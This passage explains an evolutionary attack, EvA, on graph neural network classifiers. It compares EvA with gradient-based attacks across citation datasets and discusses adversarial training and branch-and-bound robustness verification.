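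In the standard setup, the population has 1,024 candidates. EvA runs the model on each attacked graph and keeps the candidates that give the lowest accuracy. To choose a parent for a new candidate, it draws two candidates at random and takes the stronger one. It then cuts the edge lists of two parents at the same places and joins alternate pieces. With one cut in the middle, for example, edges (3, 8, 15, 20) and (5, 9, 11, 30) produce (3, 8, 11, 30). The standard setup uses 30 cuts. Finally, EvA replaces about 1% of the entries with random edges and starts the next of its 500 rounds.

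Most random edges would be useless, so EvA draws new edges that touch at least one attacked node the model still classifies correctly. On large graphs, it can also divide the attacked nodes into groups and attack them one after another, giving each group a share of the budget and keeping the earlier flips.

### Results by dataset and budget

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowers accuracy by about 11% more, on average across their experiments, than the best earlier attack. They mainly compare EvA with the block version of the projected gradient attack by Geisler and colleagues. The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network under both attacks, averaged over five splits of the data. The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes.

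| Dataset | Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | Gradient | 76.4 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| Cora ML | EvA | 74.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 35.4 |
| Citeseer | Gradient | 87.4 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| Citeseer | EvA | 86.7 | 72.7 | 58.3 | 44.3 |
| PubMed | Gradient | 75.0 | 64.2 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| PubMed | EvA | 72.6 | 56.2 | 42.9 | 39.1 |

The difference is at most 2.4 points with a budget of 1% and 12 to 17 points with a budget of 10%. It varies a lot between models and graphs. On Cora ML with a budget of 10%, a graph attention network keeps 49.6% accuracy under the gradient attack and only 15.3% under EvA. On two graphs of products that Amazon customers often buy together, EvA is stronger by 1 to 5 points.

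EvA does not find the optimum either, and it sometimes does worse than a gradient attack. One set of tests limits how much each node's number of edges may grow. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe EvA as consistently better in this setting, but on PubMed with a budget of 20%, the gradient attack adapted to this limit lowers the graph convolutional network's accuracy to 54.1%, while EvA lowers it only to 60.5%. On the much larger citation graph Ogbn-Arxiv, with a budget of 1%, EvA without groups lowers accuracy from 70.5% to 66.9%, and the gradient attack lowers it to 66.3%. Dividing the nodes into groups allows EvA to lower accuracy to 61.1%.

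Akhondzadeh and colleagues find that more computation does not noticeably improve the gradient attack, whether they increase its block size from 500 possible flips to 4 million or increase the number of steps. EvA, however, keeps getting stronger with a larger population and more rounds. On Ogbn-Arxiv, the gradient attack remains far behind EvA with groups even when its block size is increased from 3 million flips to 10 million.

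### What explains the gap

Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to gradients that mispredict the effect of a whole flip, to interactions between flips, and to the use of a differentiable loss in place of accuracy.

The experiments isolate only the effect of the loss. They start from an earlier genetic attack that uses a log-likelihood loss, and change its objective and its mutations one at a time. On Cora ML with a budget of 5%, accuracy under the original attack is 78.9%. Better mutations alone lower it to 72.5%, using accuracy as the objective alone lowers it to 54.0%, and both changes together lower it to 53.0%. The gradient attack lowers accuracy to 66.5%, so a genetic search with a poor loss is weaker than the relaxation.

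But the gradient attack uses Geisler and colleagues' tanh loss, the hyperbolic tangent of the negative margin, not that poor loss. EvA does only slightly worse with the tanh loss than with accuracy. The difference between a differentiable loss and accuracy therefore explains little of EvA's lead over this attack. Most of the lead must come from how the two methods search, including the relaxation and the rounding.

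The evidence on gradients and interactions is less direct. Akhondzadeh and colleagues find several cases of both problems at each node they examine in Cora ML. Such errors are common, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they weaken the attack, and the relaxed search can correct some of them as it runs.

Attacks on single nodes provide some further evidence, because both methods then use the same tanh loss. The gradient attack does better with one flip, but EvA does better with two or more. With up to ten flips allowed, the gradient attack fails on 16 nodes of Cora ML and EvA fails on 2. This pattern fits the explanation, since a single flip has no other flips to interact with, but it would also fit if the loss from rounding grew with the budget.

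Akhondzadeh and colleagues add that a greedy method can find the best attack for budgets of up to two flips. This isn't true in general, because a greedy method picks flips one at a time and can miss two that work only together.

On Ogbn-Arxiv, dividing the attacked nodes into groups makes the gradient attack much stronger too, although EvA with groups stays ahead. The gradient attack still uses the same loss and fractional flips, but each search is smaller and it rounds after every group, so it optimizes later groups with the earlier flips already whole. At least part of its shortfall on this dataset therefore comes from the search or the rounding, and a better procedure can recover that part without giving up relaxation. Comparing the loss just before and after rounding would help separate the two causes.

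### The case for relaxation

EvA is strong because it evaluates the model many times. In the standard setup it tests up to $1{,}024 \times 500 = 512{,}000$ attacked graphs, while the gradient attack takes 600 steps. The difference in running time is smaller, because EvA can combine many attacked graphs into one large graph and evaluate them in a single pass. On PubMed, the two attacks are about equally strong when both run for less than a minute, and EvA is stronger when they run for longer. An attacker who can query the model only a few thousand times cannot run EvA at this scale.

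A differentiable loss also gives information that accuracy does not. For a single node, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so every failed attack gets the same score and a genetic search becomes a random one. EvA therefore switches to the tanh loss for single nodes. For other goals, not needing a gradient is an advantage. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use EvA to reduce the share of nodes with a robustness certificate, a quantity that involves majority votes over random samples and is hard to differentiate.

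Speed matters most in adversarial training, where the defender trains the model on attacked data and must keep generating new attacks. Khalil and colleagues found their exact program too slow for this. Gradient attacks are fast enough, and training against them also makes the model more robust to stronger attacks. On Cora ML with a budget of 10%, training against the block gradient attack raises a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 58.5% to 64.1% under that attack, and from 42.0% to 49.1% under EvA. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that training against EvA adds no significant robustness beyond this.

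A defender can also run exact search only on the inputs where the gradient attack fails. Jia and Rinard do this in the last ten rounds of training their larger CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under the strongest attack rises from 20.1% to 22.6%.

### Three starting margins

In the example with flips A, B and C and a budget of 8, what we can conclude about the model's robustness depends on its starting margin. Thresholding the relaxed solution gives B with C, which lowers the margin by 12. The best attack, A with C, lowers it by 13, and the dual bound shows that no allowed attack lowers it by more than 13.6.

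| Starting margin | After B with C | After A with C | Lowest margin the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

At 12.5, the classifier is vulnerable, but the rounded attack fails and makes it look robust. At 13.3, the classifier is robust, but the bound can't prove it. At 14, the bound proves the classifier is robust, so there is no need to search for an attack. The rounded attack fails in all three cases, so its result alone can't distinguish them.

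The effects in this example are whole numbers, so a bound of 13.6 implies a maximum of 13 and would prove robustness for a margin of 13.3 as well. A neural network's scores are not whole numbers, so the solver has to tighten the bound by splitting the problem, here into attacks without A and attacks with A. Without A, the best relaxed attack is B with C, which lowers the margin by 12. With A, 3 units of the budget remain, and the best relaxed attack spends them on three quarters of B, for a total of 13.25. No attack can therefore lower the margin by more than 13.25, which proves that the classifier is robust when the margin is 13.3.

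The part with A, at 12.5, needs another split, this time on B. A and B together exceed the budget. Without B, the solver finds A and C, the attack that thresholding missed.

Exact solvers rely on this procedure, called branch and bound. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a fast local search like the one GAMS tested. The local search finds actual attacks, which give an upper bound on the minimum margin, while relaxations give a lower bound. The verifier keeps splitting until the two bounds nearly meet or one of them shows whether an attack can succeed.
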